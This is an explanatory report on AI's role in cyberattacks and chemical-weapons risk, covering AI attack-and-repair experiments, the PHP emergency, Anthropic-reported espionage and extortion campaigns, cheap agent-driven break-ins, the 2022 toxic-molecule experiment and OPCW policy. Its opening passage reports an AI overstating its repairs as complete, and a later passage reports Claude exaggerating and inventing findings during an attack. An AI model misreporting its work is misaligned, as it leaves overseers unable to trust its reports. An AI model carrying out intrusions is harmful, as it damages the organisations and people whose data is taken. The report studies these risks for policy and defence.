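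The repairs often failed under further attack. Another attack succeeded in 92 of the 524 test periods (nearly 18 per cent) in which a defender's work had stopped the original attack. In a harsher experiment, an AI attacker that could read each repair and respond to it won 115 of 117 rounds. That figure exaggerates the attackers' skill, because many rounds belonged to the same running contest and attackers also won whenever a repair broke the program or stopped it from building, though such repairs are useless to the program's owner too. AI systems also overstated their work. An AI reported 12 repairs on the unpublished flaws as complete, but 9 of them did not get full marks.

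Several limits make it hard to generalize from these results to real attacks and repairs. Heldt and colleagues chose software that they knew well, so the flaws are not a representative sample. An attack needs only one way in, while a repair must close it and keep the program working, so equal scores would not mean equal ability. The AI also worked alone on both tasks. In practice, a programmer can review a proposed repair before anyone installs it, and experienced staff might catch many of the failures, but AI attacks may happen too fast to leave time for that review.

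The experiment also leaves out two stages that matter in practice. Finding the flaw favours defenders who search their own software first, and getting every owner to install the repair favours attackers.

### The PHP emergency

The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Security researchers audited it with OpenAI and Google models, found two critical flaws and reported them, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026.

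AI had so far helped the defenders, but word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were repaired. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Readers lost some of their access before anyone had attacked those sites, and a count of successful attacks would not include that loss.

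A released fix can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. AI could shorten that work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the owners who still have the flaw install the fix every two days. If attackers need ten days to build a working attack, only 1 in 32 owners is still exposed when the attack is ready. If AI cuts the ten days to two, half are still exposed, which gives the attackers 16 times as many targets.

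By 26 October, attackers had successfully attacked decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The lack of reported mass attacks is encouraging, but it covers only the first five days, and owners may not yet have noticed quiet intrusions. It is unclear how much fast repair, sites limiting access, and attackers being slower than feared each contributed.

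The case supports both sides of the argument about releasing models. Researchers could not have used AI to find the flaws if developers had kept capable models to themselves. But website owners benefited greatly from a few days without an attack, as supporters of early access for defenders would predict. The leak, which no rule on AI developers would have prevented, shows how easily owners can lose that time.

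Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. A hospital that lets an agent change its live systems risks interrupting treatment, while an intruder loses little if their agent breaks something. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI's progress had changed the risks for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours. Large companies can try to do that, but small ones often depend on a supplier who visits once a month.

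Software makers, meanwhile, were repairing flaws at an unprecedented rate. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use, fixed more than a thousand in a single month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, none of the weaknesses involved was new. Those victims needed the known flaws dealt with, so a better search for unknown ones would not have protected them.

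## What hackers have done with AI so far

In published accounts of real attacks from 2024, hackers used AI for advice, writing and disguise. By 2026, AI carried out part of the attack itself in nearly half of the reported cases. Test results changed in a similar way over the same period, but real attacks are harder to study because victims rarely publish details, AI companies see only what happens on their own models, and nobody knows how many attacks go unnoticed.

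### The count of reported attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list kept by the security writer Daniel Miessler, covers cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or plausibly did. It had 289 entries by 17 November 2026.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
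| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The third column combines 25 attacks that AI ran on its own with 67 that it ran partly on its own. In the other 197, AI only assisted a person. If attacks continue at the same pace, 2026 would end with about 200, two and a half times the 2025 total.

Each entry has a grade for the strength of the evidence that AI was involved. For the 146 "confirmed" attacks, the AI developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as the developer's records. For the 110 "strong" ones, a credible firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are "suspected", because the evidence is thin or second-hand or comes from the attacker's boast. The grades don't measure damage. One confirmed entry is a 2024 attempt to fool an employee of LastPass, a password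 company, by imitating the chief executive's voice, and the employee ignored it.

Of the list's 289 entries, 201 depend on one publisher, 57 have two or more independent publishers, and 31 are known only through another database of incidents. A single announcement can also add several entries. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 date from February, when Microsoft and OpenAI jointly named five state-linked groups that had used ChatGPT. Miessler (2026) admits in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that the list has gaps and errors, and asks readers for corrections.

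The list also includes fraud that involves no hacking. All five entries for 2023, and at least ten of the 27 for 2024, concern faked voices, faces or video. In one case, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with imitations of colleagues. Some fakes do lead to hacking, as when criminals use a faked voice to obtain a password. Leaving out all the fakes would remove almost half of the entries for 2023 and 2024, and the later rise would look even steeper unless fakes are just as common among the newer entries.

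More reporting could explain part of the rise. If security firms wrote up twice as many of the cases they saw, the count would double even if the number of attacks stayed the same. More reporting is a weaker explanation for the change in what AI did. Firms may prefer to publish striking cases, but they presumably had the same preference in 2024, and none of that year's reports described AI doing attack work.

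### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the best-known case, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, in mid-September 2025. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

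People chose the targets, approved the move from looking around to breaking in, and decided which data to take. Claude mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

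Claude also made errors that hindered the attackers. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check all its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside specialists were suspicious of Anthropic's account. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, objected that Anthropic had left out the indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders check whether the same attacker has targeted them. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) collected harsher reactions, including some that called the account "made up". Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, thought the practical effect on defenders "should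 likely be zero", since existing detection methods would still work. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that others disputed the 90 per cent figure.

Anthropic had to correct its announcement a day later, which didn't help its credibility. It had first written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, but the right figure was thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that he could not disclose all of the evidence for the link to China.

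The 90 per cent figure also depends on what counts as work. It covers the tactical steps but leaves out the work people did to build the system that divided the attack into tasks and passed them to Claude. Without that system, there would have been no campaign. The attackers also relied mostly on ordinary, freely available hacking tools, so they might have managed some of the break-ins by hand, and the figure doesn't show how many.

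Later events have made the central claim more believable. By October 2026 an investigator outside Anthropic had watched coding agents carry out whole intrusions with almost no human direction. The attribution to China is harder to check, because part of the evidence is still private.

### Criminals with little skill or few hands

A case that Anthropic reported in August 2025 gives some support to the fear that AI will turn novices into capable criminals. A seller based in the United Kingdom used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built or repaired the essential parts without AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists the case as confirmed. The sale of ransomware doesn't show that it was used successfully, because the buyers still had to get it onto somebody's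 computer.

In the same month, Anthropic described an extortionist who had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic considered the espionage campaign an escalation because people had still closely directed the extortionist's intrusions.

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described larger thefts. It covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of the criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it online for anyone to see so that the company would pay them. They also got into an airline's systems, which contained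 tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to steal data from roughly 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the same affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate accounts, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

Anthropic's cases are good evidence that one person can now do the work of a team. They are weaker support for its conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", because Anthropic can't tell what the same people would have managed without AI. One case involved affiliates of ShinyHunters, which had carried out large thefts before, so they were hardly beginners. In another, a lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The activist built custom tools with Claude's help and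 ran the operation for a month on stolen access to AI.

Anthropic tries to estimate uplift, in this case the extra harm people did with AI, from the speed, scale and depth of each operation. These estimates are an investigator's judgements, because a real crime has no comparison group. Anthropic also warns that its cases are the most notable ones it found and "aren't typical misuse". Only one case, which involved illicit copying of a model's abilities, concerned Fable or Mythos, the company's two most capable families of models.

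### State-linked groups

One operation that Anthropic stopped was Russian. The company's evidence fits earlier public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were especially interested in military drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

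The group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It also had agents check whether security products detected its tools and rebuild any that were detected. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers by learning to recognise their tools, which forces attackers to spend time and money on new ones. Anthropic thinks a capable group could now, "at least in theory", replace its tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them.

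Microsoft had independently described one part of the operation, an attack on companies that run hotel wifi, in July 2026, and this time Anthropic published technical traces that defenders can look for. What AI added is still uncertain. The US government blames the same Russian service for the SolarWinds breach of 2020, which reached several federal departments long before coding agents existed. A group that skilled would have stolen a lot in 2026 without AI, though perhaps from fewer victims at once.

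A Chinese-speaking group in the same report better shows how AI-assisted hacking may spread. At least two of its members were undergraduates. The group targeted roughly 50 organisations, took students' personal data from an education company and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Its agents also searched security products and network equipment around the clock for unknown flaws, and one search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Some may not be usable. But Britain's cybersecurity agency found that the AI-assisted attacks it described in November used only known flaws, so a steady supply of new ones would make the threat worse.

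### A hundred companies for $5,000

In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen copies of Cairn, a freely available AI problem-solving platform, being used for malicious activity. Their users had accidentally left them visible on the internet, so he could watch what several hackers were doing. The most active, a Chinese speaker, began using AI agents on 25 September to attack shopping websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long.

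By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies, according to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Claims Journal. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. The campaign seemed to use both DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, and Fagerland estimated that it had cost $5,000 in AI fees, or about $50 per success. Fagerland, who has worked in the field for nearly three decades, was impressed by some of the techniques and told Reuters they were not "script kiddie stuff", meaning the work of novices who run other people's tools.

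The evidence is better than in most cases because Fagerland saw the attacks as they happened and Reuters separately reviewed the hacker's records. The damage is less certain, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the affected site held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was still investigating a site run by a supplier. Two smaller businesses confirmed they were victims, and the others did not reply.

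Other attacks that autumn did more obvious harm. Another of the hackers Fagerland watched stole a large collection of credit card data. In September the Israeli firm Gambit Security reported that an attacker using AI agents had breached 25 companies and taken at least 600,000 card records. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes an October attack on OpenCode, a coding platform, in which the attackers got into the accounts of 1.4 per cent of its users and some people lost as much as $1,700. *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (The Hacker News, 2026), published in November, describes a single attacker who took the dispatch records and also collected data from organisations in three countries.

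### Malware that uses AI

Security firms also collect malware, software written to do harm on someone else's computer, and look for signs of AI in it. Their findings are much less alarming. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 samples with some connection to AI. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reports that only 12 (3 per cent) appeared on computers that the company protects, and that its products blocked all 12.

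Most of the other 393 were never meant to hurt anyone. Researchers wrote many of them to demonstrate an idea, and companies uploaded others to test their own defences. Some were ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product to attract victims. Even the count of 12 overstates the role of AI, since Unit 42 included one of them only because it arrived with AI-themed bait. Seven others were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think a language model partly wrote.

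Miessler's survey of hacking tools shows a similar gap. Of 154 freely available programs that let AI agents carry out attacks, he found 14 in real operations and could connect only seven to confirmed breaches.

In November 2025, Google's threat researchers described five examples of a rarer kind of malware, which sends requests to a language model while it is running. They had seen three in real operations, including one that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine, and considered the other two experimental. Such lists can easily mislead. The security firm ESET announced one of the experimental examples, PromptLock, in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a prototype from researchers at New York University.

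The figure of 12 in 405 is the share of known files that turned up among one company's customers, not a success rate. One of the 12 appeared at more than 50 organisations. The sample could not include malware that nobody had yet linked to AI. The company also sells the products that did the blocking, and people without such protection may have fared worse.

Unit 42 published the study in August 2026, but its records of customers' computers end in June 2025, three months before Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign. Coding agents also often attack with tools that administrators and testers use every day, and a search for AI-linked malware would miss those attacks. The study is therefore good evidence that malware written with AI had achieved little by mid-2025, but it can't show what agents have achieved since. Later in 2026, Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, thought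 that AI-assisted attacks still didn't require organisations to redesign their defences, though he saw the first signs that attackers were adopting AI.

### Why attacks can rise while most attempts fail

A growing list of attacks and a low success rate can both be accurate because they measure different things. *AI Hacking Incidents* counts operations. The espionage campaign, with about 30 targets, is one entry, and so is a single faked phone call that fooled nobody. A success rate is the share of targets that an attacker manages to break into. The number of victims depends on both, and on how many targets each operation tries:

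victims = operations × targets per operation × chance of success per target

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers run 100 operations in one year, each against 20 targets, and 20 per cent of the attempts succeed. They break into 400 organisations. The next year they run 300 operations, and AI agents let them try 200 targets in each. Many of these targets are better protected, so only 5 per cent of the attempts succeed, but the hackers still break into 3,000 organisations. The number of victims is seven and a half times as high, although the success rate has fallen by three-quarters. If investigators write up one operation in ten, the number of published cases only triples, from 10 to 30, and so understates the increase in victims.

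The campaign that Fagerland watched fits this pattern. About 100 of its 1,200 attempts succeeded, or roughly 8 per cent. That rate would have been ruinous for a human team that spent a day on each site, but each attempt cost this hacker about $4 in AI fees, so the failures hardly mattered.

Better defences would have helped the victims more than they would have deterred the hacker. If every shop on the list had improved its security enough to halve the success rate, about 50 of them would have escaped, but the hacker would still have paid only $100 for each remaining break-in.

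## The 2022 drug-discovery experiment and chemical weapons

While the evidence on AI and hacking now includes hundreds of reported attacks, the best-known evidence on chemical weapons is a single computer experiment that a small American drug company published in March 2022. The company's molecule generator normally avoids toxic compounds. When the staff made it favour them instead, it proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including known nerve agents. Nobody made or tested any of them. The experiment showed how easily specialists can turn a drug-design tool to a harmful purpose. Critics replied that designing a molecule on a computer is far from producing a weapon, and that attackers have little use for new poisons because existing ones already work.

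### An invitation from Spiez

Switzerland has held the Spiez CONVERGENCE conference every two years since 2014. Its hosts are Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and a security research centre at ETH Zurich. They invite scientists whose work might affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons to meet industry and government officials. According to Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, many speakers rethink their research when asked, "What harm could your research do?"

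In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases, received an invitation to give a talk. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, prepared it. They had always used predictions of toxicity to discard dangerous candidates, and they decided to see what would happen if they rewarded toxicity instead. Urbina found the result "a little surreal" because the work differed so little from an ordinary day at the company. They presented the work in 2021 and published it with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory.

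Besides known nerve agents, the output included many new molecules, some with a higher predicted toxicity than any known chemical weapon. The known agents are the best sign that the software was generating dangerous compounds, since the researchers had not entered their structures. But the researchers had pointed the software towards compounds of that kind, and the presence of known agents in the output does little to show whether the new molecules are as poisonous.

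The researchers stopped there, without checking whether anyone could make the new molecules or narrowing the list to the most promising ones. Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they had judged it correctly, saying that once they had demonstrated the threat, they had a duty not to take it further.

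### What the researchers asked for

Urbina and his co-authors kept the details of their method out of the published paper, although the journal's reviewers saw them. The company also said it would restrict access to its models in future. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) summarises what the four wanted from others:

- Companies would let outsiders use their models only through an online interface, and would release code and data on request.
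- Universities would strengthen ethical training for science students and extend it to computing students, who may never have heard of chemical weapons law.
- Funders and review boards would ask applicants to describe the wider effects of their research.
- Scientists would discuss misuse at their main conferences, and anyone who learned of someone designing poisons could call a hotline to the authorities.

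Ekins told Scientific American that an interface could limit who used a model, how many molecules each person generated and how toxic those molecules were likely to be. A waiting list would give the company time to check users' credentials. These controls would give a molecule generator some of the safeguards of a hosted language model. They would do less to prevent misuse elsewhere in the field, because the company's software resembled open-source programs that anyone could download.

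The training and the hotline would work mainly on people who mean well. In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, Evans (2022) objected that good intentions and better training are not enough, and that governing such risks requires attention to the social contexts in which scientists work. Brackmann and colleagues, including Invernizzi, put more faith in awareness. In their experience, the problem is more often that researchers don't know their work could do harm than that they intend harm. The experiment is a fair example, since Ekins and Urbina had worked on toxicity for years without considering misuse. Awareness changed what they did with their own software, but it would not deter someone who wanted to poison people.

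Lentzos hoped the work would be a starting point for policy, and the researchers briefed the White House science office on it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, thought new regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology helped to develop weapons.

### Predictions and false alarms

Chris von Csefalvay, who writes about computational chemistry, published the fullest criticism a month after publication of the experiment. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), he agreed that the tools could be misused and said that practically everyone in the field already knew it. But he denied that the experiment brought anyone closer to an attack.

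His first reason was the quality of the predictions. A toxicity model learns from compounds whose effects scientists have measured and estimates the effects of untested compounds. Drug companies know how often such estimates fail. Some candidates that should work have no effect in patients, and others turn out to be toxic in unexpected ways.

Even a fairly accurate model can produce a list made up mostly of errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software examines 1 million compounds, of which 1,000 really are extremely toxic. It recognises 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the rest:

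- correct alarms: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- false alarms: 999,000 × 0.04 = 39,960

In a list of almost 41,000 predicted poisons, only about 2 per cent might actually be poisonous. Nobody knows the real proportion for the 2022 list, because finding out would mean making the compounds. It could be much higher, since a generator that searches for toxic structures does not examine compounds at random. Still, a count of 40,000 is a poor guide to how many new poisons the software found.

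*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of computational methods in cancer research, argues that the experiment showed how easily a tool can be redirected, and that this is the hazard, whether or not these particular molecules are toxic. That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the experiment because nobody tested the results. It does not fully answer von Csefalvay, because a redirected tool is dangerous only to the extent that its answers are right and somebody can act on them.

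### From a structure to a weapon

Anyone who wants to act on the experiment's results has to make the compound, survive handling it and spread it among people. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (2024) quotes the security scholar Margaret Kosal as saying that this takes advanced chemistry and engineering even for known poisons. New compounds are harder still because nobody has studied their properties. Von Csefalvay adds that no model of the time could reliably predict whether a compound was practical to make, and that toxicity is only one of several things a weapon requires.

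Attackers may also have little reason to seek new agents. The Aum Shinrikyo cult chose sarin, a known nerve agent, for its 1995 attack without using AI. Marc-Michael Blum, in a reply titled "No chemical killer AI (yet)", pointed out that chemists already know how to make the traditional agents, which makes them easier to use than anything new. Brackmann and colleagues agree, although one of them co-wrote the paper Blum was criticising. Von Csefalvay saw no reason to want anything deadlier than the existing nerve agents, and noted that the standard antidotes should work against new ones of the same type. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist quoted by The Japan Times (2022), also thought new agents were probably not worth the extra work for an attacker.

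It helps to treat an attack as a chain, as Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, do. An attacker has to get through every step, and each one demands some expertise or resources. Much simplified, the chance of success is a product:

chance of success = chance of finding a suitable poison × chance of making it × chance of spreading it

An attacker willing to use a known agent has already completed the first step, so the chance of success at that step is 1. If the other two chances are each 1 in 10, again invented figures, the attack has a 1 in 100 chance of success, and even the best molecule generator would not raise it. Software that doubled the chance of making the poison would raise it to 2 in 100. On this view, the 2022 experiment concerned the step where an attacker needs the least help.

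Several replies weaken that conclusion without overturning it. Elana Fertig, a specialist in quantitative cancer research at Johns Hopkins University, told Scientific American that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. This matters most for a state, which has the chemists to follow up a long list. Urbina and his co-authors also pointed out that many companies make compounds to order, and described the business as poorly regulated, with few if any checks on new and extremely toxic substances. Unless the supplier checked its customers and asked what the order was for, an attacker might therefore be able to pay for some of the skill needed, but would still have to find a way to spread the poison.

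One reassurance from 2022 is also weaker now. The Japan Times argued that computers were unlikely to invent new weapons because they had not proved good at inventing new drugs, but several AI-designed drug candidates have since reached phase 2 clinical trials. However, the companies behind them had laboratories, money and lawful access to materials, and the early stages of such work still take two or three years at best.

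Von Csefalvay acknowledged that an agent would interest attackers if it needed no listed ingredients, had new effects or escaped the usual detectors. He thought the models of 2022 could not help with any of these, but four years later the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was less sure.

### The OPCW's study of design software and automated laboratories

A temporary group under the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board wrote *Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026. Its 15 members came from universities, the technology and chemical industries and the board itself. They spent 2025 hearing from specialists and agreed on 16 recommendations, many of them about the organisation's own use of AI, for instance in training inspectors. The part on misuse deals mainly with two technologies.

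One is design software, which includes programs that propose molecules and programs that plan how to make a given molecule by working backwards to simpler ingredients. The group writes that anyone who wanted to make a chemical weapon illegally used to need a great deal of tacit knowledge, as well as materials and equipment. Planning software can reduce the thinking and time required. Some vendors do little or nothing to check users' identities, and open-source versions run on private computers, where no vendor can see the requests.

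The other is the automated laboratory. A recent RAND study identified 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories, where robots do the work for distant clients. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses the results of each experiment to choose the next. Most self-driving laboratories still belong to advanced research centres, but companies are starting to sell standard components for them. The group worries about the combination of the two technologies. If a client designs a compound on one continent and robots make it on another, the client never buys chemicals or equipment, and authorities who monitor such purchases will see only part of the activity.

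Automation can also make misuse easier to trace, because an automated laboratory can record every instruction it receives, whereas a chemist working privately may keep no notes. The group mentions such records as a possible benefit if operators design and manage their systems to keep them. One policy review the group cites describes the security problems of autonomous laboratories as manageable if people remain accountable and the computers are secure.

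The group's evidence is less clear about how much expertise the software replaces. The group relies largely on reviews of the technology and on the 2022 experiment, which it interprets as illustrating that such models can reduce the expertise needed to explore dangerous compounds. The experiment cannot show that by itself, because the people who ran it had built the software and had years of experience in the field, and no novice tried to do the same.

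### Vendors, warning signs and partnerships

The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it has to rely on persuasion. The group wants its staff to keep an up-to-date list of vendors of design and planning software, paying most attention to products that anyone can use without verification. Staff would tell the vendors about the Chemical Weapons Convention and encourage them to adopt safeguards such as identity checks, filters that block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and tests for dangerous abilities before release. Such contact could be useful with companies as small as Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which laws written for frontier developers may not reach, but it can do little about open-source software that has no vendor.

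The group also recommends a list of warning signs that national authorities could use. Examples include obtaining toxic chemicals for no legitimate reason, unusual patterns of requests to planning software, anonymous access for sensitive work, and rapid development of new ingredients. The group wants the list to also cover accidents, since a user who trusts the software too much may make something dangerous without meaning to.

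These signs can justify questioning a user, but they are weaker as evidence of misuse. Toxicologists study poisons as part of their job, and a drug company may hide its requests so that competitors cannot guess what it is working on. If dishonest users are very rare, most alerts will concern honest ones, for the same reason that most entries on a long list of predicted poisons may be false. Authorities would need staff who could tell honest users from dishonest ones. They would also need to receive the information, and a vendor that does not know its users' names has little to pass on.

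The third recommendation is to form partnerships with AI developers, chemists, professional societies and scientific journals. The OPCW has done similar work before through its Hague Ethical Guidelines, which set out responsible practice for chemists, and professional societies have helped to spread similar codes. Journals matter because their editors decide how much of a method to publish, as the reviewers of the 2022 paper had to. In 2025 the US National Academies brought editors and scientific societies together to discuss the same problem for computer models in biology.

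### Compounds that are on no list

The convention's ban covers new poisons, but routine verification is based on lists of chemicals. Governments declare facilities and activities involving listed chemicals, and the OPCW checks the declarations and sends inspectors. According to the working group, thousands of possible chemicals related to known agents may be about as lethal yet fall outside the current controls. A factory or laboratory that made one would be breaking the law, even though no declaration would be incomplete.

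Member states can lengthen the lists, and in 2020 they added four entries for nerve agents to the strictest one. The OPCW has trouble choosing protective and detection equipment for these substances because so little public information exists on them. Adding thousands of hypothetical compounds would worsen that problem and add to the paperwork the OPCW already struggles to handle. Around 90 states submit declarations, which run from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of those states use non-standard formats, sometimes handwritten, which staff have to type in.

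The group proposes that the OPCW use the tools attackers might use before they do. AI could help it study compounds related to known agents and look for ways to make agents without listed ingredients. Such methods are one of the exceptions von Csefalvay named, and the group considers them a realistic gap in the system. Models could also predict the chemical signature of a compound that no laboratory has in stock, so that investigators could recognise it in a sample. Detectors usually compare measurements with a library of known substances, which works poorly for new ones.

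This plan has two problems. The predictions are no more reliable for inspectors than for anyone else, though inspectors can have accredited laboratories check them. A catalogue of lethal, uncontrolled compounds would also be valuable to the people it is meant to stop. The OPCW already keeps sensitive information on computers cut off from outside networks, but member states could hardly act on warnings they were not allowed to read.

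### Withholding chemical data

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the models. Developers could leave the most sensitive compounds out of the training data, or blur that part of the data before sharing it. Either measure would affect every model trained on the altered data, including models that run on private computers. Campbell and colleagues tested both measures in 2026. As a harmless stand-in for toxicity, they used how readily a compound dissolves in a fatty liquid compared with water, and they labelled the compounds with the highest values "sensitive".

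Leaving the sensitive compounds out achieved little. When they made up 10 or 50 per cent of the data, the model predicted them about as well without having seen them, because it could extrapolate from the rest. Blurring worked better. Campbell and colleagues replaced each sensitive molecule with a similar one but kept the original measurement, so that the model learned something slightly false. They judged accuracy by how well the predicted ranking of compounds matched the true one. The losses at the strongest blurring were as follows:

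| Share of data labelled sensitive | Loss of accuracy on sensitive compounds | Loss of accuracy on all others |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 12% |
| 50% | 77% | 38% |
| 90% | 113% | 60% |

A loss of 100 per cent means that the model's ranking was no better than chance, and a slightly larger loss means that it was slightly worse than chance. Blurring removed the unwanted ability with only modest damage to the rest of the model when a small share of the data was sensitive, but it ruined much of the model for all users when that share was large. Blurred models were also harder to repair by further training than models trained without the sensitive data, except when most of the data was sensitive.

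Blurring harms science beyond the losses shown in the last column. It makes a model inaccurate about the sensitive compounds, which for toxicity are the ones safety scientists most need it to predict correctly. A chemist who relied on such a model might not notice that a promising medicine, or a by-product of making it, was extremely poisonous. Campbell and colleagues accept that accurate toxicity predictions prevent accidental harm, and that a precaution can be self-defeating if it blocks research that protects people from more likely dangers.

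Knowledge of poisons has also produced medicines. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* reports that doctors who examined soldiers exposed to mustard gas found low counts of white blood cells, which led researchers to treatments for leukaemia and lymphoma. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had used its generator to look for drugs that act on the same target in the body as nerve agents, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease. Campbell and colleagues suggest using the convention's lists to set the initial boundary of the sensitive region, then letting panels of experts, security specialists and members of the public revise it.

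The method has not yet passed a test on real toxicity data, where dangerous and harmless compounds may be harder to separate. It is aimed at individuals and small groups, since a state could remeasure the compounds itself. It also cannot affect complete copies of public data that people have already downloaded. It seems most useful for new datasets that their owners would otherwise keep secret, with the full version available to scientists who can show why they need it.

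### Language models and novices

Users of molecule generators and planning software still need some knowledge of chemistry. A language model answers questions in ordinary prose, so it is more likely to help a novice, and it could also help with the later steps in the chain. There is little evidence on whether language models actually help novices with chemical weapons. The OPCW's working group warns that they can help people who want to undermine the convention, but it cites no trial comparing novices doing chemistry with and without a language model.

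*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2026), a review, judges that specialised equipment, regulated ingredients and tacit knowledge currently limit the risk, but that the models are gradually overcoming these barriers. It bases this partly on research in which language models produced written routes to dangerous compounds. Such results show that a model will answer, and perhaps that the answer looks right to an expert, but not that a beginner could follow it or would do better with it than with a textbook. The review cites evaluations of biological threats for its claim that models help non-experts with troubleshooting and tacit knowledge.

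Results from biology may offer clues about chemistry, but they may not carry over. Growing a virus and making a toxic compound go wrong in different ways, and a model that is good at diagnosing one kind of failure may be poor at the other. Researchers could test uplift in chemistry directly by asking beginners to make a harmless compound, about as difficult to make as a toxic one, in a supervised laboratory, half of them with a language model and half without. Until someone publishes such a trial, estimates of that uplift will rest on what models write and on what experts think a novice could do with it.

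## What trials show about AI help with biology

Researchers have run laboratory trials of AI help in biology, but not in chemistry. In the largest, held in the summer of 2025, beginners with a language model were no more likely to finish a demanding series of tasks than those with only the internet. But in a different group of beginners, who answered biology questions on a screen, those with models of the same generation did far better than those without, and sometimes better than experts.

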